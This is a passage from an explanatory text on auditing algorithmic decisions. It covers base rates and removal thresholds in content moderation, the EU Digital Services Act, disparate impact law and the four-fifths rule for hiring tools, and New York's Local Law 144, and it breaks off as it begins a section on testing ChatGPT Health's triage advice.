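The defamation study also shows how much a legal decision can depend on more than a post's text. The scheme stops when a post makes a factual claim, because a court would need evidence on whether the claim is true. When the signs from the last three questions conflict, a judge has to balance free expression against the victim's honour. In their own step-by-step labels, Gnadt and colleagues counted undecided posts as not punishable, giving the speaker the benefit of the doubt, but they note that the opposite choice would be reasonable for a tool that refers posts to reviewers. The authorities also usually prosecute these offences only if the victim applies, which a classifier can't determine from a tweet.

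### Why rare violations lead to wrongful removals

Most posts on a large platform are lawful, so a low error rate on lawful posts can still produce more wrongful removals than correct ones. Suppose 1% of a million posts are unlawful, and the platform removes everything its classifier flags. If the classifier flags 95% of the unlawful posts and 2% of the lawful ones, the platform removes 9,500 posts correctly and 19,800 wrongly.

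| | Unlawful | Lawful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 9,500 | 19,800 | 29,300 |
| Left up | 500 | 970,200 | 970,700 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier is right about 979,700 posts, so its accuracy is about 98%. But 19,800 of its 29,300 removals, or about 68%, are wrong. A system that removed nothing would have an accuracy of 99%. A real system, GPT-5 mini with Rulemapping, found none of the nine unlawful posts in the expert's sample and still had an accuracy of 90%. For nine in ten removals to be correct at the same recall, the classifier in the table could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of lawful posts.

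A precision figure from a test set therefore may not apply to a live platform. The published results imply that about 9% of the posts in von Cossel's main comparison were unlawful. If only 1% were unlawful, and the error rate on lawful posts stayed the same, Mistral Large's precision would fall from 0.86 to a little under 0.40. The fall might be smaller in practice, because the lawful posts in a hate speech test are probably harder to judge than ordinary posts.

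The 2% in the example is higher than a large platform could accept. According to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, TikTok removed about 175 million videos in the last quarter of 2025, or about 0.5% of uploads. Even if every removal had been wrong, TikTok would have removed only about 0.5% of permitted videos. Even so, it reinstated 8.4 million of the removed videos after further review.

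An auditor can estimate precision by relabelling a small random sample of removed posts under the full rule. Estimating recall takes much more labelling. In the example, only 500 of the 970,700 posts left up are unlawful, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about five. The auditor should therefore sample more heavily where violations are likely, such as among posts that users reported or that scored just below the threshold, and then weight the results to represent all posts.

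### Setting the threshold

A classifier usually gives each post a score, and someone has to choose the score above which the platform removes it. Let p be the probability that a post violates the norm. Let c_FP be the cost of a false positive, which means removing a permitted post, and c_FN the cost of a false negative, which means leaving up a violation. Removing the post is a mistake only if it is permitted, so the expected cost of removal is (1 − p) × c_FP. The expected cost of leaving it up is p × c_FN. Removal has the lower expected cost when

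(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN,

which is the same as

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a wrongful removal and a missed violation are equally serious, the platform should remove posts that are more than 50% likely to be violations. If a wrongful removal is four times as serious as a missed violation, the threshold rises to 80%. If a missed violation is ten times as serious as a wrongful removal, it falls to about 9%.

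An auditor can also use the formula to infer from an existing threshold how seriously the platform treats wrongful removals relative to missed violations. If the probabilities are accurate, every removed post is at least as likely to be a violation as the threshold requires, so precision can't be lower than the threshold. In the example of a million posts, precision was 32%, so the threshold was no higher than 32%. The platform was therefore treating a wrongful removal as less than half as serious as a missed violation, even if nobody chose this deliberately.

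A platform can also send posts to human reviewers. Suppose it assigns a loss of 4 to a wrongful removal, 1 to a missed violation and 0.2 to a review, and that reviewers always decide correctly. To minimize its expected loss, the platform should leave up posts with less than a 20% probability of being violations, automatically remove those above 95%, and send the rest to a reviewer. Without review, it would remove everything above 80%.

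The formula requires p to be the probability that a post violates the norm. If p is the probability that the post contains nudity, a breast cancer photograph that the classifier scores confidently will exceed any reasonable threshold. The formula also treats every mistake of the same kind as equally harmful, so a platform needs different thresholds for violations that differ in seriousness. The Oversight Board accepted that Facebook may need fast automated removal for child abuse images and for intimate images shared without consent, because the harm is immediate and irreparable. It did not accept automated removal of adult nudity without safeguards, and it told Facebook to remove abusive images under the policies that address them instead of over-enforcing the nudity rule.

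Data can't determine how serious each kind of mistake is. For unlawful content, legislators and courts have the authority to weigh wrongful restrictions of speech against the harm the law is meant to prevent, and lawyers should translate their decisions into numerical weights for each kind of mistake. For a platform's own rules, the people responsible for the policy should set the weights after hearing from both speakers and the people harmful posts affect. They should publish their reasons, because the platform bears only part of the harm from either kind of mistake. Engineers can then calculate the threshold and report how many mistakes of each kind to expect.

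### What the EU's Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act is the EU's main law on how online services handle illegal content and enforce their own rules. The text, which the Council of the EU (2022) published, requires more than accurate decisions:

| Article | Main duties | What an auditor should check |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Explain moderation rules and tools in plain language, and enforce the rules diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard to users' rights | Whether users can find every exception, and whether the system applies it |
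| 15 | Publish a report at least once a year, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools | Which posts the platform tested, and who decided the correct answers |
| 17 | Tell affected users the facts relied on, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automation, and how to challenge the decision | Whether each notice gives the true ground for that decision |
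| 20 | Accept free complaints for at least six months, and have qualified staff supervise the decisions, which can't be solely automated | Whether a person considers the complaint and can reverse the decision |
| 21 | Cooperate in good faith with a certified independent body that the user chooses | Whether users learn of this option, and what the platform does when it loses |

The settlement bodies in Article 21 must normally decide within 90 days. Their decisions don't bind the platform, but the platform pays their fees if the user wins, and users pay little or nothing either way. Micro and small enterprises are generally exempt from Articles 15, 20 and 21.

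A correct removal can breach several of these duties. The notice about the breast cancer post cited a rulebook that omitted the relevant exception, and it did not mention automation. The Act did not apply to that post, but a notice like that would probably fall short of Article 17 even if the post had broken the rules. If a platform cites section 130(1) when it removes a post that denies the Holocaust, the removal may be lawful under section 130(3), but the stated ground is wrong and the user can't properly contest the removal.

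Article 15 does not define accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, point out that the share of correct predictions is an unsuitable measure when violations are rare, and that the Act does not specify which data to test on or which answers count as correct. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations* has since standardised the reports. It required platforms to collect data in a common format from July 2025, with the first reports due in early 2026. The reports include precision and recall as well as accuracy. The Commission says the volume of moderation decisions is now easy to compare across platforms. Error rates are harder to compare, because two platforms can fill in the same form using different samples and different standards for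 a correct decision.

TikTok's reports show why the choice of measure matters. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of that year. For the second half, Social Media Today reports about 112 million removals, 93.8% of them made without human review, and 97.6% precision for automated decisions. Accuracy and precision measure different things, so the lower percentage does not mean that the system became worse. If 2.4% of the automated removals were wrong, TikTok wrongly removed about 2.5 million items in six months. In the first half of 2026, it removed around 104 million uploads, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today.

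Appeals also provide evidence. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions users appealed through the platforms' internal systems. In the first half of 2025, independent settlement bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

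Neither percentage is an error rate for moderation as a whole, because users choose which decisions to challenge. Suppose a platform makes a million automated removals, of which 97.6% are correct and 24,000 are wrong. Users appeal 40,000 of the removals, and the platform correctly reverses 30% of those, or 12,000. The precision of 97.6% and the reversal rate of 30% are both accurate, but half of the wrongly removed posts stay down. To estimate how many wrongly removed posts stay down on a real platform, an auditor has to sample removals that nobody appealed.

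The Commission also reports that platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms, not to remove content reported as illegal. An auditor will therefore usually compare decisions with a company policy rather than a statute like section 130. Article 14 still applies, so a platform can't justify a disproportionate removal merely by showing that it followed its policy.

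Regulators can pursue procedural failures without calculating an error rate. According to Slaughter and May, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not given users compliant ways to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. If the finding is correct, Meta would be in breach regardless of its classifiers' precision.

### Judging the system or the single decision

Some scholars think that focusing on individual mistakes misunderstands moderation at this scale. Douek (2021) argues in *Governing Online Speech* that a platform with billions of posts will always make mistakes, so it has to decide what error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error it prefers, and that it should also weigh the interests of people other than the speaker. On this view, a wrongful removal does not by itself show that the rule or the system is unacceptable.

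Douek's example is Facebook's ban on advertisements for medical face masks in March 2020, meant to stop people from exploiting the pandemic. A month later, automated enforcement was obstructing volunteers who sewed masks for medical workers, while some scammers' advertisements still ran. Stricter enforcement would have stopped more scammers but also more volunteers. Facebook could have improved its detector, but with any given detector, it had to accept more of one mistake to reduce the other. Douek wants platforms to disclose their error rates and explain such choices, because when no answer is obviously right, people are more likely to accept a decision if they can see how the platform reached it.

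Douek's *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) adds that correcting individual errors is too slow and reactive a way to govern moderation, and that regulators should examine the decisions platforms make before any case arises. For a classifier, these would include the choice of labels, the threshold and the number of reviewers. The argument is convincing about where most errors come from. Restoring one breast cancer photograph does little for the next user if the detector still can't read the caption, whereas Instagram's change to the detector affected thousands of posts.

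On an individual-rights view, however, a good average doesn't compensate the person whose post a platform wrongly removed. The Oversight Board held that the Instagram user had a right to be heard and to receive a reasoned decision, even though Facebook had already restored the post. It also found that restoring the post in December could not undo its absence throughout the October campaign. An appeal that succeeds after an election or a health campaign may restore the post without repairing the harm, so auditors should measure how long restoration takes as well as how often it happens.

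Averages can also hide which groups the mistakes affect. A system with a precision of 97.6% could still remove every breast cancer awareness post if those posts were a small share of all removals. The Board noted that enforcing Facebook's nudity rule inaccurately would particularly affect women, because the rule treats male and female nipples differently. Part of this objection is compatible with Douek's approach, since a platform can report error rates for each exception and affected group, but an individual's claim to a hearing does not depend on whether those rates are high.

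In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, a 2023 response to Douek, Klonick objects to calling some parts of moderation systemic and others not, because she thinks systems thinking should cover both "the ocean and the wave". The breast cancer case supports her point. One user's complaint uncovered an error that Facebook had not noticed, and led to recommendations for regular audits and a change in the detector.

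The two views can still recommend different policies. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 20,000 posts a month and restores 12,000 of them on appeal, leaving 8,000 uncorrected. It could move its entire appeals budget into better detection, which would reduce wrongful removals to 6,000 but restore none of them. The change is an improvement if the only measure is how many posts stay wrongly removed. A defender of individual rights would reject it because users would have no way to challenge those 6,000 removals. Someone who takes Douek's view could also reject it because the platform would lose an important source of information about its mistakes. In the EU, Article 20 prohibits the change for all but the smallest platforms, however accurate the new detector is.

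## Auditing a hiring tool for discrimination

A single rejected job application seldom reveals whether a hiring tool discriminates, so auditors compare groups of applicants. They usually calculate an *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants, the impact ratio is 0.74. In a US court, the ratio is only one kind of evidence on the first of three questions the court considers, although many developers treat a ratio of 0.8 or more as compliance with US discrimination law.

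### The three steps of a disparate impact case

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Besides intentional discrimination, it covers *disparate impact*, which occurs when a practice that looks neutral disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognised this form of discrimination in 1971 in *Griggs*, which concerned a company that required a high-school diploma and used a general intelligence test. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court held that a lack of intent does not excuse requirements that work as "built-in headwinds" against a group and have little to do with job performance.

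Congress added the doctrine to the statute in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that is hostile to the doctrine, summarises the three steps of a case:

1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job in question and consistent with business necessity.
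3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. Lawyers call this a *less discriminatory alternative*.

Because of the word "particular" in the first step, an auditor needs the hiring tool's own results as well as the list of people the employer finally hired. In *Wards Cove* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that white workers held most of one group of jobs and non-white workers held most of another, but the Supreme Court required them to identify which hiring practices had produced the difference.

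The second step is to ask of the tool, as Burrows (2026) does in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII. Federal guidelines accept three kinds of evidence: that scores predict job performance, that the test is a fair sample of the work, or that it measures a characteristic the job depends on. Evidence that scores predict performance is only as good as the employer's record of performance.

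Raghavan and Kim observe in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that very few claimants win at the third step. That step still gives a developer a reason to compare models before choosing one, because the least discriminatory of several equally accurate models is the easiest to defend.

### The four-fifths rule in the federal guidelines

The 0.8 threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC (1978) adopted jointly with three other parts of the federal government. Under section 1607.4(D), a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate "will generally be regarded by the Federal enforcement agencies as evidence" of adverse impact, and a higher rate generally will not. The same paragraph lists exceptions in both directions:

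- A smaller difference can still be adverse impact if it is significant in statistical and practical terms, or if the employer has disproportionately discouraged one group from applying.
- A larger difference may not be adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has produced an unusual pool of applicants.

The agencies wanted a practical way to decide which employers to investigate. Raghavan and Kim explain that an employer could expect a demand for evidence that its test was valid, which is expensive to produce, if the test fell below the threshold, but usually not otherwise. The guidelines state that the agencies do not use the rule to resolve individual complaints.

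Courts have mostly declined to adopt the rule as a legal test. The Supreme Court said in 1988 that the rule had provided no more than "a rule of thumb for the courts". Judges rely more on significance tests, which estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. A ratio below 0.8 is sometimes enough for the first step, and a ratio above 0.8 doesn't automatically clear the employer.

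Under the guidelines, the agencies also look first at the whole selection process, and usually examine its parts only if the whole has an adverse impact. Suppose a screening tool passes 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and interviewers then hire 20 people from each group. The final result is equal, so the agencies would normally not examine the tool. But the women the tool wrongly rejected never had an interview, and the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced final result is no defence to a claim like theirs.

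### How a rule of thumb became a software metric

Developers can now calculate a quantity called "disparate impact" with standard fairness software. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace it to a definition that Feldman and colleagues published in 2015. Under that definition, a dataset has disparate impact if

P(yes | minority group) / P(yes | majority group) ≤ 0.8,

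where P(yes | group) is the share of the group that receives the favourable decision. Watkins and colleagues show how this differs from the sentence in the guidelines:

1. The guidelines treat a low ratio as evidence for certain agencies. In the definition, a low ratio *is* disparate impact.
2. The guidelines concern selection for employment. The definition covers any favourable outcome, such as a loan.
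3. The guidelines apply to race, sex and ethnic group. The definition accepts any characteristic that divides people into two groups.
4. The guidelines compare each group with the one that has the highest rate. The definition compares the minority with the majority.

The last change can reverse the result. If an employer selects 30% of majority applicants and 50% of minority applicants, the ratio under the guidelines is 0.6, which suggests adverse impact on the majority. The software metric is 1.67, which indicates no problem.

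The metric also depends on which outcome a developer counts as favourable. If a test selects 90% of white applicants and 73% of Black applicants, the ratio of selection rates is 0.81, just above the threshold, but the same test rejects Black applicants 2.7 times as often as white applicants.

A court also has to decide whom to compare, and a program can't determine that from a dataset. Watkins and colleagues give the example of women who apply to be firefighters in Brooklyn. The proper comparison might be with the population of Brooklyn or of the whole city, and the answer can depend on the purpose of the statute and the facts of the case. They conclude that the metric is irrelevant to whether the law has been broken. This is slightly overstated, because courts sometimes accept a low ratio as enough to start a case. But the ratio alone can't decide the case, since it includes nothing about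 the job or the alternatives.

### Two tools that the ratio misjudges

Tool A screens 100 men and 100 women for a job. Half of each group is qualified.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants selected | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 48 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 12 of 50 | 25 of 50 |

The impact ratio is 50% divided by 60%, or 0.83, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule. The gap is not statistically significant either. If the tool were equally likely to select men and women, chance would produce a gap this large about 16% of the time.

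For qualified applicants, though, the selection rates are 96% for men and 50% for women, a ratio of 0.52. A gap that large would almost never arise by chance. The tool selects qualified and unqualified women at the same rate, so for women it is no better than a coin toss. Raghavan and Kim call a difference in accuracy between groups *differential validity*. This difference can do further harm after hiring. Half of the selected women are unqualified, compared with a fifth of the selected men, so a manager who saw only the people hired might conclude that women are worse at the job.

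A woman whom Tool A rejected would have trouble proving any of this. Her lawyer can count who was selected, but nobody observes how the rejected applicants would have performed. The developer may have that information in its training data, so an auditor should ask for it before the tool is in use.

Tool B scores a practical test for welders. It passes 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 0.67, and chance would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time. This is probably enough for the first step. The employer then has to show that the test is related to the job. Showing this should not be difficult if applicants make the same kinds of joint the workshop makes every day.

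The case then depends on whether another test would select equally good workers with less disparity between men and women. Suppose the employer's test requires overhead welding with heavy equipment, although the workshop does almost all its welding at a bench. A bench test passes 57 men and 50 women, a ratio of 0.88, and the people it selects do equally good work. If the employer refuses to adopt the bench test, it can lose the case even though its own test was valid. If no such alternative exists, Tool B can be lawful with a ratio of 0.67.

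Two other passages in the guidelines would matter here. One cautions employers against selecting for skills that new staff normally learn in a brief orientation, if doing so has an adverse impact. The other warns that evidence good enough to justify a pass mark may not justify ranking applicants by score. A test might show who can weld safely without showing that someone who scored 95 will weld better than someone who scored 85.

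### Small samples and selective employers

Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each select 30% of men and 20% of women, so the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 0.67 at both. One firm chose from 100 men and 100 women, the other from 10 of each. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, its ratio would still have been 0.67, but men would have had the lower rate.

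The smaller firm could not have passed. It had five places and equal numbers of male and female applicants, so the most even split possible was three to two. Even at the larger firm, chance would produce a gap of that size about 10% of the time, above the 5% limit that many courts and researchers use.

The four-fifths rule is unreliable when applicant numbers are modest. If an employer draws 50 names at random from 100 men and 100 women, one sex's selection rate will be less than four-fifths of the other's about 40% of the time. With ten times as many applicants and places, this happens only about once in 200 draws.

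Significance tests have the opposite weakness. With enough applicants, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so a large employer can fail the test because of its size. An auditor should therefore report the selection rates, their ratio, the number of applicants and the significance test result together.

The ratio also depends on how selective an employer is. In another of Raghavan and Kim's examples, one employer hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants, and another hires 90% and 73%. The ratios are 0.75 and 0.81, so only the first employer falls below the 0.8 threshold. But for every 1,000 applicants from each group, the first hires five fewer Black applicants than white applicants, and the second hires 170 fewer. Which gap is more serious depends on the job and the reason for the difference.

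Many tools produce a score rather than a yes/no decision, and the employer chooses a cut-off or works down a ranked list. A vendor can choose a cut-off at which men and women pass at equal rates even if men hold nearly all the highest scores. If recruiters then call the highest scorers first, the first calls will go mostly to men despite the equal pass rates.

### From auditing afterwards to optimising beforehand

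An auditor who applies the four-fifths rule to past decisions learns what happened to real applicants. Developers also use the rule in advance, as a condition the model must meet during training. Raghavan and Kim describe this as changing the learning algorithm's instructions so that it finds the most accurate model whose ratio of selection rates is at least four-fifths. In practice, vendors often test a finished model, remove the data that contribute to a disparity, rebuild the model, and repeat until it passes.

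This may be a sincere attempt to avoid discrimination. It is also a good way to avoid a lawsuit, because an employer whose figures show no disparity may never have to prove that its tool is related to the job. Goodhart's law applies fairly strongly here because the people who benefit from a high ratio also control the model and the test data.

Tool A could have come from this kind of training. Suppose an earlier version selected the same 60 men but only 30 women, 15 of them qualified, giving a ratio of 0.5. The developer adjusts the model to favour features that are more common among women, and it now selects 50 women, which raises the ratio to 0.83. But its scores still contain no information about which women are qualified, so 10 of the 20 extra women are qualified. A developer who had looked for the cause might have found that the model penalised gaps in employment.

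Raghavan and Kim point out that a model that makes purely random predictions passes any test of equal selection rates. Its expected selection rates are equal across groups, although the rates in a small sample can differ enough by chance to fail the test. Such a model is useless to an employer, so passing the test is little evidence that a tool selects the right people.

A developer also has to guess who will apply. A model may select men and women at equal rates in New York but not in Atlanta, or stop doing so when the labour market changes. Some tools search a website's profiles and recommend ten people to a recruiter. Nobody has applied in these cases, so the relevant pool could be everyone on the site, everyone in the industry or everyone with the right qualifications, and each choice gives a different ratio.

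A vendor that chooses its own test data can easily manipulate the result. Suppose the data contain 100 men, of whom the model selects 60, and 100 women, of whom it selects 40. The vendor adds 50 outstanding women, and the model selects them all. The model now selects 90 of 150 women, or 60%, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's rises from 0.67 to 1 without any change to the model.

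Raghavan and Kim want audits before deployment to include three further measures, which developers can calculate because their training data record outcomes:

- *Predictive validity* is how accurately the tool predicts the outcome overall, for example its precision and recall at the cut-off the employer will use.
- *Differential validity* is how much that accuracy differs between groups. It would have exposed Tool A.
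- *Subgroup calibration* is whether the scores are calibrated across groups, as the health-cost algorithm's were for cost but not for illness.

They also argue that passing an audit should not protect a firm from later claims. If it did, firms would have more reason to choose audit data that makes the tool look fair, and the first reliable evidence about real applicants would come only after the firm was protected.

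### Why simple ratios are still worth calculating

These extra measures all depend on the recorded outcome, which may reflect discrimination. Suppose a company promoted 40% of its men and 20% of its equally able women. A model that reproduces those decisions without error has perfect precision and recall for both sexes, and its scores are calibrated. It passes every test that relies on the company's records, even though it selects women at half the rate of men, an impact ratio of 0.5.

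Ratios can catch this because they require only each applicant's group and whether the tool selected that person. An employer can calculate them on the first day, without waiting two years to see who stayed in the job. They also cover every applicant, including those whose performance nobody will ever observe. Despite their criticism, Raghavan and Kim want to keep such comparisons as a check on poor or biased measures of outcomes.

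A low ratio of selection rates can also give a firm a reason to look for a model with a smaller disparity. Developers can often build several models that are equally accurate overall but produce different disparities, and a firm that stops at the first accurate one will not discover the others.

The ratio is therefore a reasonable way to decide which tools to investigate first, but it is misleading when an employer uses it to decide which tools need no investigation. Wrongly flagging Tool B leads to a validity study that the employer should probably have done anyway, but wrongly clearing Tool A leaves half of the qualified women without an interview.

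### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City turned the impact ratio into a legal duty. *Local Law 144* regulates automated tools that employers use for hiring and promotion, and enforcement began in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the first law in the world to require firms to carry out and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers have three main obligations:

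- hire an independent auditor every year to calculate selection or scoring rates, and the resulting impact ratios, by sex and by race or ethnicity;
- publish a summary of the latest audit on a website;
- tell candidates that they will use such a tool and what it assesses, and how to request an alternative process or an accommodation.

The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day. None of the three obligations requires a particular ratio. Tool A's employer would publish a ratio of 0.83 and Tool B's a ratio of 0.67, and a reader would probably draw the wrong conclusion about both. The audit requires no evidence that a tool measures ability to do the job or that the employer considered alternatives, so it covers only part of the first step in a disparate impact case. It also leaves out disability and age. The preferred term in *Null Compliance* is "disparate impact audit"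 rather than "bias audit" because the law requires measuring only one kind of bias against a few groups.

For tools that give scores, the city's rules define the scoring rate as the share of a group that scores above the median. An employer may use the scores very differently. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 men and 480 women score above the median. The published ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 80 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

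An employer may also decide that the law does not apply to its tool. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. A tool is not covered, for example, if a recruiter gives its score and the interview equal weight.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential instances. DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

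The department relied mainly on complaints, but the city's 311 hotline misdirected 75% of the test calls that auditors made about hiring tools. Rejected candidates are also unlikely to know that software caused their rejection, so a small number of complaints is poor evidence that employers comply.

These figures show whether companies met the law's audit and disclosure requirements. They do not show that 17 tools discriminated or that the others were fair. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations, including better complaint handling and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. The city has also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), which orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

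### US law in late 2026

Federal agencies have largely stopped supporting disparate impact claims. An executive order of April 2025 told them to eliminate the use of this kind of liability as far as possible. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. Its argument is as follows:

1. The Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal outcomes.
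2. Nearly every job requirement affects one protected group more than another.
3. Employers who can be liable for a disparity have a reason to base decisions on race in order to avoid it.
4. The government can't pressure employers into discrimination that it could not lawfully practise itself.
5. Disparate impact liability must therefore be limited to practices that strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

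The opinion keeps the three steps but changes how hard each one is:

| Step | Text of the statute | Office of Legal Counsel's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity | A particular practice causes a disparate impact | From the start of the case, the claimant must show that the practice itself, and not outside factors, caused it |
| Justification | The practice is job related and consistent with business necessity | The employer need only show that it is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose |
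| Alternative | The employer refuses an alternative practice | The claimant must give particular evidence that an available alternative is equally effective and has less impact |

The second and largest change is that the opinion presumes selection procedures such as aptitude tests are related to the job, and allows liability only for irrational or arbitrary practices. Tool B's employer would win easily. The claimants in *Griggs* might have struggled, since their employer could have said that a general intelligence test was helpful.

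The opinion's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion exam, saw that white candidates had done better, and discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court held that this was itself discrimination, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost such a claim. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former equal employment officials argue that the majority in *Ricci* had already resolved the conflict between disparate treatment and disparate impact claims, and that the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. The Office answers that the fear of liability influences employers even when they would have won.

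That concern about incentives is justified where employers adjust their results to reach a ratio, a practice Raghavan and Kim also criticise. It is a much weaker objection to the second step, because an employer can show that a test measures what the job requires, or replace it with a better test for everyone, without considering any applicant's race.

The opinion changes federal agencies' conduct more than employers' legal duties. It does not have the force of law, and employers can still face disparate impact claims under Title VII, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that private and state-law claims also survive. Employers will certainly ask courts to accept the new reading, and courts will have to decide whether to do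 so.

The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, National Law Review reports. OPM, the agency that oversees federal hiring, has already removed references to the guidelines from its regulations but kept the requirement that federal employment practices be job-related. Rescission would remove the best-known source of the four-fifths rule but would not change Title VII itself. The EEOC acknowledges in its regulatory plan that its power to make binding rules under Title VII covers only procedure, records and reporting, so the guidelines on what counts as discrimination never had the status of legislation.

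Employers still have to keep records. On 24 June 2026, two weeks after the opinion, the White House's regulatory office renewed the guidelines' record-keeping requirements until June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026). But in July the EEOC (2026) proposed ending its requirement that employers report workforce data by race and sex. If that requirement ends, outsiders will have fewer ways to notice a disparity, and an employer's own records will become more important as evidence.

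States and cities can go further than the federal government. Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in effect since 1 January 2026, prohibit discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and require employers to give notice when they use AI this way (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). An employer that recruits in several states therefore can't rely on the federal retreat, and an auditor should record which law each test is meant to satisfy.

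### EU law and contextual equality

EU law has no four-fifths rule. Under its equality directives, *indirect discrimination* occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show that the criterion is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. To show necessity, the employer must establish that no less harmful criterion would serve the aim equally well, whereas US law requires the claimant to show that such an alternative exists.

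The EU's Court of Justice considered how large a disadvantage has to be in *Seymour-Smith* (1999). A British rule protected employees against unfair dismissal only after two years' service, a condition that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met, for a ratio of 0.89. The Court thought these figures did not appear to show that a considerably smaller percentage of women than men met the condition, but added that a lesser disparity could be evidence of discrimination if it persisted over a long period. An annual audit that reports only the latest ratio would miss such a disparity.

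Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell call the case-by-case approach of European courts *contextual equality*. This approach makes it harder for a developer to know in advance whether a tool is lawful, but it lets a court consider facts that a fixed threshold leaves out.

The statistic that Wachter and colleagues propose to give judges is *conditional demographic disparity*. It compares a group's share of the rejected applicants with its share of the selected ones, first overall and then among people who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as the job they applied for. Suppose a company fills two kinds of job:

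| | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 60 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
| Design | 4 of 20 | 20 of 100 |
| Both | 64 of 120 | 32 of 120 |

Overall, women are 61% of the rejected applicants and 33% of those selected, and the impact ratio is 0.5. Within each job, however, the company selects men and women at exactly the same rate. The overall disparity arises because most women applied for the design jobs, which were harder to get.

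Whether this clears the company depends on why the women applied where they did. If they chose freely between the two jobs, the figures for each job are the fairer comparison. If the company's website steered women towards design, those figures would hide the discrimination, and a judge could rely on the overall disparity instead.

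## Testing triage advice from the model's answer to the patient's care

Triage sorts patients by urgency so that they receive care as quickly as their condition requires. Evaluators usually check only whether a system picks the same urgency category as clinicians. *Under-triage* rates a case as less urgent than it is, which can delay life-saving treatment. *Over-triage* rates a case as more urgent than it is, which wastes the patient's time and money and crowds emergency departments.

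Most published tests measure only whether a chatbot that advises the public picks the right category. The chatbot can do that and still not satisfy the norm, because the person has to understand the advice, act on it and find someone to provide the care.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within weeks the company reported about 40 million daily users, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). The first independent safety test came from Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. Three physicians independently assigned each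 of these 60 vignettes, or short written cases, to a four-level scale:

- A: stay at home and watch the symptoms
- B: book an appointment for some time in the coming weeks
- C: have a medical assessment in the next one to two days
- D: leave for an emergency department immediately

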